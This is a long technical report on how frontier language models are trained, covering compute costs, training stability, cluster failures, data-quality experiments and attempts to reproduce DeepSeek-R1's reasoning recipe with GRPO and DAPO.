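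Technical reports leave out failed experiments mostly because there are so many. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, an open recipe for the later stages of training, writes in Interconnects that the team evaluated about 1,000 saved models, hundreds of them from experimental runs. Microsoft trained several thousand small models just to study data mixtures. Few readers would want a full list of failures, but it would save money for a team about to repeat one of them.

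Neither Microsoft's report nor DeepSeek's has a section on what the research cost. Readers can estimate the compute of the final run with the usual formula, counting only the parameters active for each token. This gives about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning, and about 10²⁵ for the pretraining of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. The trial runs could easily add as much again. To compare two data mixtures for an earlier generation of models, Microsoft trained two large models that, by the same formula, together used about four-fifths as much compute as the final run. A government that judged the difficulty of a recipe from the final run alone would underestimate the compute needed to find it, though someone who starts from the published result can skip some of that search.

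Developers give some reason to think that the missing data matters. Microsoft writes that it repeatedly found careful work on data quality to be "paramount" for both pretraining and later reasoning, but it doesn't quantify the effect. Moonshot reports a roughly 2.5-fold improvement over Kimi K2 in how efficiently its model turns compute into performance, which it attributes to changes in architecture together with better training and data recipes. The architecture is public, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the undisclosed data.

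The complete recipe for Olmo 3 is public, so developers who withhold their own recipes protect only what their models do better than Olmo 3. Detailed documentation also saves labour. Lambert estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply an approach like Tülu 3's, and that pushing the frontier takes about ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. His estimate covers only the later stages of training, after someone else has pretrained the model, and he names compute as the biggest bottleneck even there.

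## Records of large training runs: stability and infrastructure

Compute is useful for training only if a team can keep thousands of chips working together on one model for weeks. Reports on finished models tend to cover this work briefly, but some developers have published failure counts, software descriptions and candid accounts of what went wrong.

### Loss spikes and their remedies

Engineers call a model's error in predicting text its *loss*. In a healthy run, the loss falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A *loss spike* is a sudden increase. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on preventing spikes, detects them by comparing each loss with the median of the previous 101. Many spikes disappear within a few steps, but sometimes the loss stays high or keeps climbing, and the team has to return to a saved copy of the model and change something before trying again.

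Hugging Face writes that training becomes unstable more often at larger scale, for reasons its engineers don't fully understand. Each failure also wastes more computing time. Repeating six hours of work takes about 49,000 chip-hours on 8,192 chips, compared with 2,300 on 384 chips.

*Kimi K2* describes one cause of instability. A language model's *attention heads* control how much each token draws on the others. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a key for another, then multiplies them to get a score called a logit. If the parameters that produce the queries and keys keep growing, the logits can become so large that a small change in the parameters abruptly shifts the head's attention. When Moonshot trained a 53-billion-parameter test model with the Muon algorithm, the largest logits soon passed 1,000, a level that the company says usually makes training unstable.

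*Gradient clipping* limits how far a single batch can move the parameters. The gradient, *g*, is a list of numbers that shows how the loss would change with each parameter. If its overall size, ‖*g*‖, exceeds a limit *c*, the training program shrinks the whole list:

*g* ← *g* × min(1, *c* / ‖*g*‖)

Microsoft capped the size of gradients at 1 when training MAI-Thinking-1, so a gradient of size 5 would be scaled down to a fifth of its size. This limits the damage from one bad batch, but the parameters can still grow too large over thousands of ordinary steps.

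*Query-key normalisation* acts on the logits more directly. It rescales every query and key to a standard size before the head multiplies them. Microsoft also used it. Moonshot couldn't use it for Kimi K2, because its attention design never fully reconstructs the keys when the model is in use.

Moonshot instead invented QK-Clip, which shrinks the parameters themselves. After each training step, the program checks the largest logit, *S*, that each head produced. If *S* is above a threshold τ, the program rescales that head's query and key parameters, *W*q and *W*k:

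γ = τ / *S*

*W*q ← √γ × *W*q and *W*k ← √γ × *W*k

Each logit is the product of a query and a key, so these two changes together multiply it by γ. Moonshot set the threshold τ to 100. If a head's largest logit is 400, γ is a quarter and the program halves both sets of parameters. The same text would then give a largest logit of 100. The program doesn't change heads whose largest logit is below the threshold. In Kimi K2, all the heads share one part of the key, so the program leaves that part unchanged and multiplies the matching part of the query by the full γ.

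Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip *MuonClip* and used it to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. The largest logits soon reached the limit of 100, then settled into a lower range after about 30% of the training steps. The logits above 1,000 came from the smaller test model, so it is unclear how many spikes QK-Clip prevented in Kimi K2.

Other developers have kept large runs stable without it. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training Meta's 405-billion-parameter model produced few loss spikes and that none needed intervention. Microsoft saw several spikes early in its run, mostly on code and when too many tokens went to the same few experts, but the loss recovered without any change to the settings. A newcomer can therefore copy one of several stable recipes, though changing a recipe brings back some of the risk. Researchers are still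 working on Muon, and both *EnergyCal* and *Musec* (2026) propose new ways to stabilise it, more than a year after Kimi K2.

Reinforcement learning can become unstable for other reasons. *MAI-Thinking-1* describes models that began to mix foreign words into their reasoning. At the same time, the probabilities computed by the software that generated answers drifted away from those computed by the software that trained the models on those answers, and this eventually destabilised training. Microsoft added a penalty for non-English words, and found that preventing the model from picking very unlikely words worked about as well. The paper documents a cause that someone new to the problem might otherwise spend a long time looking for.

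### Dividing a model among chips

Kimi K2's parameters and the running totals of its gradients take up about six terabytes. That is roughly thirty times the memory of an NVIDIA B200, which is newer than the chips Moonshot used. Developers therefore have to divide the work among many chips, and they usually combine several methods.

In *data parallelism*, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes different text. The groups combine their gradients so every copy makes the same update. *Tensor parallelism* splits individual calculations, so each chip multiplies part of a large table of numbers. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them in the same server.

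*Pipeline parallelism* gives each group of chips a different set of layers, like stations on an assembly line. Some chips sit idle while the line fills and empties. Meta gives a formula for this idle time, relative to the time spent computing:

idle time = (*P* − 1) / (*V* × *M*)

*P* is the number of stations, *M* is the number of pieces each batch is cut into, and *V* is the number of separate blocks of layers at each station. With 16 stations, 64 pieces and one block per station, the idle time is 15/64, or about 23%. Using four blocks per station would cut it to 6%, but the stations would have to pass data more often.

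*Expert parallelism* places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips and sends each token to the chips that hold the experts selected for it. If too many tokens go to the same expert, the other chips wait. Microsoft spread each set of experts over 64 chips in one rack so tokens could travel over the rack's fast internal connections.

A poor arrangement leaves expensive chips waiting for data. Engineers measure this with *model FLOPs utilisation*, the share of the chips' theoretical maximum speed that goes into training the model. Meta reached 38–43% with Llama 3, while Microsoft reached about 20% with MAI-Thinking-1. These figures are a poor comparison of engineering skill because the two runs differed in other ways. Microsoft used newer chips and a model whose experts need much more communication, and it deliberately gave up some speed so that two runs with the same settings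 and hardware would produce identical models.

Even with a good recipe, low utilisation makes a training run take longer or require more chips. At 20% utilisation, Microsoft's 8,192 chips would need about 20 days to perform the 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning. At 10%, a team with the same recipe, data and chips would need about 40 days, or twice as many chips to finish in 20.

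Microsoft raised its utilisation through more than 20 improvements, most of them small. Four changes to one early version made training about 10%, 6%, 3% and 3% faster, and together raised utilisation from 18% to 22%. When the company later increased the number of experts and doubled the number of chips, utilisation fell to 16%, and its engineers had to find new improvements to get back to 20%. A rival that knew the final design would avoid some of this work, but would have to redo much of it if it used different chips.

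### How often large clusters fail

A large training job usually stops when a single chip fails, because the chips depend on each other's results at every step. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. That is 1,296 hours, so the job stopped about every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per chip, the interval for 100,000 chips would be

3.1 hours × 16,384 / 100,000 ≈ 0.5 hours

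Two newer records allow a check. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), by the cluster-management software company Lablup, records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 chips, where the Korean company Upstage trained its Solar Open model. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job at Meta on about 32,000 chips, with 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. It also estimates the failure rate for 100,000 chips. The table assumes eight chips per server.

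| Record | Chips | Time between failures | At the same rate on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 16,384 | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Lablup | 504 | 3.2 days | 23 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, measured | About 32,000 | 2.6 hours | 50 minutes |
| Salpekar and colleagues, estimated | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

The half-hour figure is a reasonable rough guide. Lablup's count is small and includes some machines that only slowed down. The measured and estimated figures from Salpekar and colleagues differ by nearly a factor of three, so the failure rate per chip probably varies from one cluster to another. Very large clusters also depend on a lot of network equipment. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a job on 100,000 chips would probably fail within half an hour even if each network link lasted five years on average.

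Recovery time matters as much as the number of failures. If a job fails every *F* minutes and takes *R* minutes to recover, it makes progress for (*F* − *R*)/*F* of the time. Ten-minute recoveries would have taken up only about 5% of Llama 3's run. With a failure every 18 minutes, the same recovery time leaves 44% of the run for training. Salpekar and colleagues therefore divided the job into 10 to 20 copies of the model, so that a failed chip stops only its own copy. In a test on 98,000 chips, this cut each pause to about three minutes, which would raise the share of time spent training to 80%.

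Few others could run that test, and even Meta could run it only once. But its engineers found many of their bugs by simulating the job on ordinary processors. One simulation of 100,000 chips revealed a nine-second delay, which they cut to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was ready.

Teams have become much better at handling failures. Meta spent 56% of OPT-175B's training time dealing with them, according to a figure cited in *ReviveMoE* (2026). With the later Llama 3, it lost less than 10% of training time, and automatic systems handled all but three interruptions. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a figure of 97% useful time for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, over three months on 9,600 chips. So at least two companies have learned to keep clusters of roughly this size running.

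Faults that don't stop the job are harder to deal with. A damaged chip can produce wrong numbers without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while it trained Gemini, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In Meta's job on 32,000 chips, corrupted or invalid numbers caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, in investigations that took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly jumped in value. Microsoft's insistence on identical results helps detect such faults, because a repeated calculation that gives a different answer points to a faulty machine.

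Slow machines also waste time without stopping a run. Microsoft lost 51 hours, about 10% of the total time, while pretraining MAI-Thinking-1. The largest part, 18 hours, was lost when training continued but ran more slowly than it should have.

### A bug that cost a trillion tokens

The fullest public account of a software fault comes from Hugging Face, which trained SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, on 384 chips. Training slowed sharply within hours. The engineers moved the data to faster storage and then replaced the program that fed it to the model. The speed recovered, but the loss looked noisier. The noise reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, and they found that the new program was reading long files from beginning to end, so a single bad file of code could fill a whole batch. They then shuffled the data, which took about an hour.

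The run then went smoothly for two days, and the loss curve looked normal. But at about one trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on tests than its predecessor had at the same point, even though the predecessor had only 1.7 billion parameters and a worse data mixture. The team had already tested nearly every other difference between the two projects. The main untested difference was tensor parallelism, which the smaller model hadn't needed.

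To check, the engineers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the new recipe, once with tensor parallelism and once without. The version with tensor parallelism did worse. They compared the parameters and found that both chips in each pair had started from the same random seed, the number that determines a model's random starting values. The two halves of the model had begun with related values, which should have been independent. The engineers fixed this by adding each chip's position in the pair to the seed, which meant changing a couple of lines.

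They found the bug within a day of noticing the poor scores, but they had to start the run again. Hugging Face reports that the restart and debugging used 46,080 chip-hours, a sixth of the main run's total. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $92,000.

The engineers recognised the noisy loss because they had seen it before, and they had saved copies of an earlier model to compare with the new one. A team without that experience or those copies might have trained the faulty model to the end and blamed the data. The next team has an easier time because the account is public and other developers, including the Allen Institute, have released copies of their models from different points in training.

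### What a newcomer can download, rent or hire

These accounts and the software behind them give good reason to doubt that infrastructure skill is a barrier. Anyone can download Megatron-LM, the training framework that Hugging Face lists for Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron models. It has 269,000 lines of code, and the guide rates it as hard for beginners, but TorchTitan, a newer framework, has about 9,000 lines. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Llama 3. It presumably means people like its own engineers, who have trained many models.

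Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the later stages of training on a single server in weeks by following an open recipe. But a single server avoids most of the problems of a large cluster, and the researcher started from a model that someone else had pretrained.

A developer can also rent a cluster and get help from the companies that supply it. When Upstage trained Solar Open, tests on two to four servers missed a storage bottleneck that appeared at 60. Five organisations, including Lablup, NVIDIA's Korean arm and the storage supplier, worked together to find the cause. Lablup says no single team could have done it, though it has an interest in saying so. A government can order suppliers to withhold this kind of help, unlike a framework that thousands of people have already downloaded.

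Experienced people are hardest to replace when the hardware or model design is new. Upstage's engineers struggled at first because the usual software didn't yet fully support their B200 chips. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models trained in Barcelona, describes similar trouble with a cluster that hadn't yet formally entered service. Staff had to resubmit the job by hand after every failure. A newcomer can avoid much of this trouble by using an established design on chips that others know well.

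These records all come from developers willing to publish them. The Salamandra team notes that complete logbooks are rare, and a company that abandons a run has little reason to write about it, so published accounts probably make large-scale training look easier than it is. They are better evidence of what a newcomer can learn for free, since anyone can read them.

The skills that remain scarce are mostly those needed to run tens of thousands of chips at once. Few organisations have that many chips. But Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on only 8,192, so a rule against general agents could fail well below the scale at which these skills become essential. The skills also don't guarantee a strong model. Meta could keep a job on 32,000 chips doing useful work at least 95% of the time, yet its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers in 2025.

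## Experiments that separate data quality from model design

Developers usually change both the training text and the model design from one model to the next, so their finished models are poor evidence of which change helped. A cleaner test is to train the same model design on different datasets, and different designs on the same dataset.

### Crossing models and data from 2019 to 2025

In September 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published a test of this kind on Patel's website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one public dataset and one published *model recipe*, meaning the architecture and training settings but not the data. The 2019 model recipe was GPT-2's, and the 2025 one was from OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The 2019 dataset, OpenWebText, has only about nine billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. The 2025 dataset, UltraFineWeb,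 is far larger, and its makers chose its text with a program trained to predict which text improves a model in practice.

Patel and Han trained combinations of these from scratch, using between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing the models' errors in predicting text would have been unfair, because each model would have an advantage on text like its own training data.

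They report the results as *compute efficiency gains*, also called compute multipliers. To find one, a researcher plots test score against training compute for the old data and the new, picks a score, and sees how much compute each curve needs to reach it:

gain = compute needed with old data / compute needed with new data

Suppose a model scores 43 after 10¹⁹ FLOP on the old data, and the same kind of model reaches 43 on the new data after 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The new data gives a gain of 5 because the model needs one-fifth of the compute. The score may rise much less, perhaps from 43 to 49 if both models get 10¹⁹ FLOP. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes such an improvement as moving the curve of score against compute to the left. If the curves for the old and new data aren't parallel, the gain depends on where it is measured, so a gain found in small runs may grow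 or shrink in large ones.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12.0-fold gain, while replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and dataset at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The sum of one number for the model recipe and one for the dataset accounted for 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes random noise and any benefit from particular pairings. A developer could therefore switch to better data without redesigning its model and still expect most of the benefit.

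The savings in compute don't multiply as neatly. Multiplying the two gains would give about 44-fold, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, which compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a similar shortfall when they combined several improvements to model design and got 7.9-fold instead of the 21.7-fold that multiplication predicted. It is therefore safer to read 12.0 and 3.7 as evidence that data mattered more in Patel and Han's runs than as exact shares of progress.

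The runs were also tiny, with the largest using about 1/700,000 of the compute that went into MAI-Thinking-1 before reinforcement learning. Patel and Han trained each of the 49 combinations only once, though they repeated the runs behind the main curves at least three times. They tuned only one major setting, the peak learning rate, and think their error bars understate the uncertainty about the model recipes.

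Data quality might matter less in a large model. Useless text does more harm in a small model, which can't absorb much, than in a large one, which has capacity to spare. Strict filtering also leaves less text, which a long training run then has to repeat many times.

The ranking of datasets can also depend on the test. The Pile, a 2020 dataset, did worse than OpenWebText, although the Pile is newer, larger and more varied. It includes code, patents, legal opinions and medical papers, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions about ordinary English. The Pile might have done better than OpenWebText on a coding test.

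The experiment left out synthetic text, expert-written data and reinforcement learning. Patel and Han say that much of the past two years' progress came from reinforcement learning, so their result covers a shrinking part of what developers do.

They also warn against concluding that model research was unimportant. They think it mainly helped by making larger runs possible, since it kept training stable and made better use of memory and chips. Experiments with small runs show almost none of this benefit. Moonshot's QK-Clip, for example, would appear useless in a run whose logits never grew too large.

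### How a filter learns what good text is

Most of the datasets Patel and Han used are different selections from the same web archive, Common Crawl, so much of the gain must come from how the datasets' makers extracted and filtered the pages.

A common filter is fastText, a small program that judges a page mainly by the words it contains. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a large study of training datasets, describes how to train one. The researchers changed almost none of the program's settings, but did try letting it consider pairs of neighbouring words as well as single ones. They spent most of their effort choosing examples of good text. One set consisted of online forum posts, each paired with its highest-voted answer.

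The program can learn to detect something other than quality from such examples. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), which proposes a rival method, examined a fastText filter trained to treat questions and answers as good text and ordinary web pages as bad. The filter made some strange choices, and the paper suggests that it had learned to mark down news articles because they weren't written as answers. A developer who used it without checking would lose good journalism and might never trace a model's weak knowledge of current affairs to the filter.

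Some damage to the data happens before filtering. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, many standard tools for extracting text from web pages drop equations and code but keep the surrounding text. Microsoft wrote special extraction programs for sites with enough valuable material to justify the work. For some other sites, it used a language model that could keep or delete passages but not write new ones.

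To test each source, Microsoft then trains a model from scratch on a mixture that is half that source and checks which scores improve on Microsoft's private tests. Few sources would get such a large share in a real run, so Microsoft also tests the sources in the full mixture at several model sizes.

To set the final proportions, it sorted its data into about ten categories. It adjusted the proportions within one category while holding the others fixed, then adjusted the balance between categories, and repeated both steps several times. It allowed no dataset to appear more than eight times. Finally, it trained models on a few of the best mixtures with about 2.8 times as much compute and chose the winner. The procedure is now public, but anyone who follows it still has to pay for the trial runs.

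### Why small trials can choose the wrong mixture

Small trials are useful only if the mixture that performs best at small scale also performs best in the final run, and Microsoft found a case where it didn't.

The reversal appeared in a test of two data mixtures in *MAI-Thinking-1*. One was about half code, and the other had much more science and mathematics. This test came before the paper's best-known trials and used far more compute. In those trials, Microsoft trained 183 small models on 61 mixtures at three sizes, and the results showed that beyond a certain point a mixture can improve a model's handling of code only by making it worse at web text.

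At five billion active parameters, a model trained on the science-heavy mixture predicted scientific text better than one trained on the code-heavy mixture, as Microsoft expected. The company then trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, for about 20 trillion tokens. The model trained on the science-heavy mixture was ahead at first, but the other overtook it about halfway through, even on the scientific text.

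Microsoft traced the problem to two sources of high-quality scientific text that contained many near copies and little variety. They made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the other. Microsoft hypothesizes that the smaller model learned a lot from these sources, while the larger one ran out of new things to learn from them. Confirming this directly would take another very large training run.

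Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, tested a closely related effect under controlled conditions. They combined a small collection of good text with a large supply of web pages. The number of times a model sees the good text is

repetitions = *T* × *h* / *n*

where *T* is the length of the run in tokens, *h* is the good text's share of the mixture and *n* is the number of tokens in the collection. Suppose the collection has 100 million tokens and makes up 20% of the mixture. A trial run of one billion tokens goes through it twice. The full run, at 16 billion tokens, goes through it 32 times. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier research in which about four passes were as useful as new text and further passes helped less and less. The short trial makes the collection look better than it will be in the full run.

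Their remedy, taken from earlier work, is to shrink the collection along with the trial. If the trial is a sixteenth as long as the full run and uses a sixteenth of the collection, the model again trains on the good text 32 times. The table gives the error in the recommended share of web text when the good text came from Wikipedia and the trial used about a sixteenth of the full run's tokens.

| Model size (parameters) | Error of an ordinary trial | Error with matched repetition |
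|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 25 points | 55 points |
| 124 million | 65 points | 20 points |
| 345 million | 75 points | 10 points |
| 757 million | 75 points | 5 points |
| 1.17 billion | 85 points | 10 points |

The ordinary trial recommended at least 85% Wikipedia text, but the best mixture for the full run contained at most 15%. Trials that matched the full run's data repetition worked far better for every model except the smallest. Ordinary trials could also find a good mixture if the researchers ran several of increasing length and extrapolated, but the four trials in the most accurate version used 94% as many tokens as the full run.

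These experiments used two or three sources, while Microsoft had hundreds, but they still explain why a published mixture is hard to copy. Mathematics made up about 5% of Microsoft's final mixture, and the company had 300 billion distinct mathematics tokens. A developer with only 100 billion who used the same percentage in an equally long run would repeat each token about 16 times, twice Microsoft's limit.

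Zhou and colleagues have released their code, and Microsoft has described its mistake. A newcomer who reads both can avoid that mistake, which lost Microsoft a very large training run.

### Millidge's argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which includes everything else. Before Patel and Han ran their experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that this second category is misleading because much of the progress in it comes from better data. His main example is that Alibaba's Qwen3 is much better than Meta's earlier Llama 2, even though he considers their architectures and training methods practically identical. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions designed to teach the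 skills that developers measure.

Millidge admits he is relying on experience and presents little detailed evidence. He proposes training a 2022 model and a 2025 model, each on data from both years, and expects the data to matter more than the model design. Patel and Han's result supports him, at least for small models.

Millidge's own example, Qwen3, is weaker support. Qwen3 was trained on more data as well as better data, so some of its advantage comes from extra compute. Millidge also says that the data closely matches what benchmarks test. He compares Qwen3 to a child drilled for an exam since birth, so its scores may exaggerate its general ability. Epoch AI thinks this effect is real but probably modest, because models carry some of what they learn over to other tasks.

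Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the progress they could account for between 2012 and 2023 to two changes in model design and sizing whose benefits grow with compute. This doesn't directly contradict Patel and Han's findings, because the two studies measured different things. The larger change was the switch to the transformer, but Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which was already a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also measured text-prediction error instead of test scores, and they ran no experiments on datasets.

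They cite one comparison that gives some reason to doubt the 12-fold figure. In *DataComp-LM*, the compute efficiency of most older web datasets differed by no more than about threefold. Those runs used between ten and a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. But the same study reported a tenfold gain for its own new dataset, so careful filtering may also produce large gains in models that aren't tiny.

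Epoch AI raises another difficulty for Millidge. Synthetic data and distillation are probably the strongest part of his case, but some estimates that try to exclude models trained with them still find very fast progress. Epoch AI concludes that data and scale both matter and that neither fully explains the numbers.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes breaks down the fall in the cost of matching GPT-2's performance, from roughly $43,000 in 2019 to about $73 with nanochat, a small open project. He suggests that this 600-fold saving might be the product of 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning methods, 6-fold from cheaper hardware and 2.5-fold from faster software. These are guesses, and Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models. Like Patel and Han, he estimates a larger gain from data than from model design, but by a smaller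 margin.

### Whether private data is better than public data

Millidge had suggested using Qwen3's training set as the 2025 data, but Alibaba hasn't released it, so outsiders can't run that version of the experiment. Patel and Han's result is good evidence that data quality matters, but because they used only public datasets, it can't show that secret data is better than public data. If anything, it weakens the case for using data as a control point, because the whole 12-fold gain came from data that anyone could download.

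Testing the value of keeping data secret would require training the same model on the best public data and on a company's private data. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by the data company DatologyAI, comes close to this test. DatologyAI used language models to rewrite web pages in more useful forms, such as questions and answers or clearer explanations, then trained models of the same design on its own data and on several public datasets.

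An eight-billion-parameter model trained on DatologyAI's data needed 23 billion tokens to match one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, a lightly filtered public dataset, a 7.7-fold gain in token efficiency. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Synth is a fairer comparison because this public dataset also consists of rewritten web pages. Compared with Nemotron-Synth, the gain was 2.7-fold, and the difference in average test score after the full 180 billion tokens was 2.6 percentage points.

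DatologyAI sells this kind of work, chose the comparisons itself and has an incentive to report a large number. Even at face value, a 2.7-fold advantage is modest for a government to rely on. In Patel and Han's experiment, public data improved by about 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, it would close a 2.7-fold gap in roughly two and a half years, though the tests and models differed. A rival that didn't want to wait could use 2.7 times as much compute, if it had enough text.

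DatologyAI started from the public dataset that *DataComp-LM* produced, and found that using a rewriting model with more than three billion parameters added little. The part it kept private was mostly its method of selecting and rewriting pages. A competitor can experiment with its own methods on the same pages.

Comparisons between finished models are less reliable, because the developers also used different amounts of compute and different training methods. In these comparisons, models from companies that did not disclose their data used to do better. *Instella* (2025) reports that earlier fully open models with three billion parameters were considerably worse than the best open-weight models on hard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

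More recently, *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) described a two-billion-parameter model trained on publicly accessible data for less than $6,900 in computing costs. The model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose training data is undisclosed. The Alibaba models date from 2024 and are slightly smaller, and Luo and colleagues used a newer architecture and optimiser. The result shows that public data is good enough to reach that level cheaply, but not what the same team could have done with Alibaba's data.

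As part of the project, Luo and colleagues also trained one version on text in random order and another on the same pool with the better-rated text towards the end. The second ordering reduced cost by a factor of 1.65. They mostly used quality ratings that came with the public datasets, so they didn't need a secret filter.

Choosing among public datasets still takes skill. According to the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025), they are hard to compare and combine because their makers collected and processed them in very different ways. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) trained models on nine public datasets under the same conditions and released results from many points during training. It also describes DataDecide, a project that compared 25 datasets. A newcomer can consult these comparisons before paying for any trials.

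None of this rules out a much larger advantage at the leading companies, whose data no outsider has tested. But if their lead comes from data, secrecy may not protect it well. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that competitors can use distillation to recover much of the value of a company's data, but not its training settings or small design tricks. He thinks this helps explain why followers catch up so quickly. Even if a company keeps its training data secret, rivals who buy access to its model can train on the outputs, unless the company limits who can use the model and how much.

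## Attempts to reproduce published reasoning recipes

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, along with a paper on how it was trained. Other teams followed the paper and at first got much worse results. Many of them published what they tried, and their reports are an unusually good record of how much missing details hurt results and how long outsiders take to replace them.

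### What DeepSeek published

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with DeepSeek's V3 base model, which had only been pretrained. They gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic without worked examples, and rewarded it for correct final answers and for labelling its reasoning separately from its answer. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

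This first model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also applied the R1-Zero method to Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller base model from Alibaba, and reported a score of 47 on AIME 2024. Anyone can download that base model, so other teams could try to reproduce the score from the same starting point.

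### Group relative policy optimisation

DeepSeek's training algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). An older method, PPO, usually trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without the second model and compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an *advantage*:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

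Here *rᵢ* is the reward for answer *i*. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the words of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely.

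If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be 2.65. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always or nearly never gets right.

If all eight answers are right, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero. (Programs add a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) The model then learns nothing from eight long answers that the developer paid to generate. The same happens if all eight are wrong. As the model improves, it gets all eight answers right on more questions, so a growing share of each batch is wasted.

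### How DAPO got from 30 to 50

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), published by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March, eight weeks after R1's release, gives the fullest account of an attempt to match DeepSeek's score of 47. The team first ran plain GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B and scored only 30. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details, and noted that other teams had run into similar trouble. Four changes raised their score to 50.

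The training program cut off answers that ran past the length limit and penalised them, even if the reasoning had been sound so far. Yu and colleagues changed this, first by ignoring such answers and then by adding a penalty that grew gradually with length. The penalty was zero up to 16,384 tokens and reached its maximum at 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens lost half a point.

Another change, *Clip-Higher*, loosened a safety limit. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer:

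ρ = current probability / earlier probability

Training stops raising a token's probability once ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, exceeds 1 + ε, and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2% before the model writes new answers, while a token at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching the limit. Unusual ideas had little chance of becoming more common, and the model's answers to a question soon became nearly identical. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2.

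They also switched to *token-level loss*, which gives every token the same weight. Plain GRPO gives every answer equal weight, so a token in a 10,000-token answer counts a tenth as much as one in a 1,000-token answer. As a result, a long stretch of gibberish was penalized very little per token.

*Dynamic sampling* discards any group whose answers are all right or all wrong, because such groups provide no training signal. It then keeps generating answers to other questions until the batch is full.

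The table gives the score after each change. Handling of overlong answers takes up two rows.

| Recipe, all on Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 | |
| + ignore answers that were cut off | 36 | 6 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 | 2 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 | 3 |
| + token-level loss | 42 | 1 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 | 8 |
| DeepSeek's reported result | 47 | |

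The smaller gains may be due to chance. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at the test, which reduces the effect of random variation between attempts but not between training runs, and their table has no error bars. The gains might also have been different if they had made the changes in another order. They say that token-level loss was useful mainly because it made training more stable.

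The overall 20-point rise is much harder to attribute to luck. But some of the original 17-point shortfall may have come from using different training problems, because Yu and colleagues assembled their own set of 17,000. They also report needing only half as many training steps as DeepSeek. This comparison slightly favors their method because the step count leaves out the answers that dynamic sampling discards.

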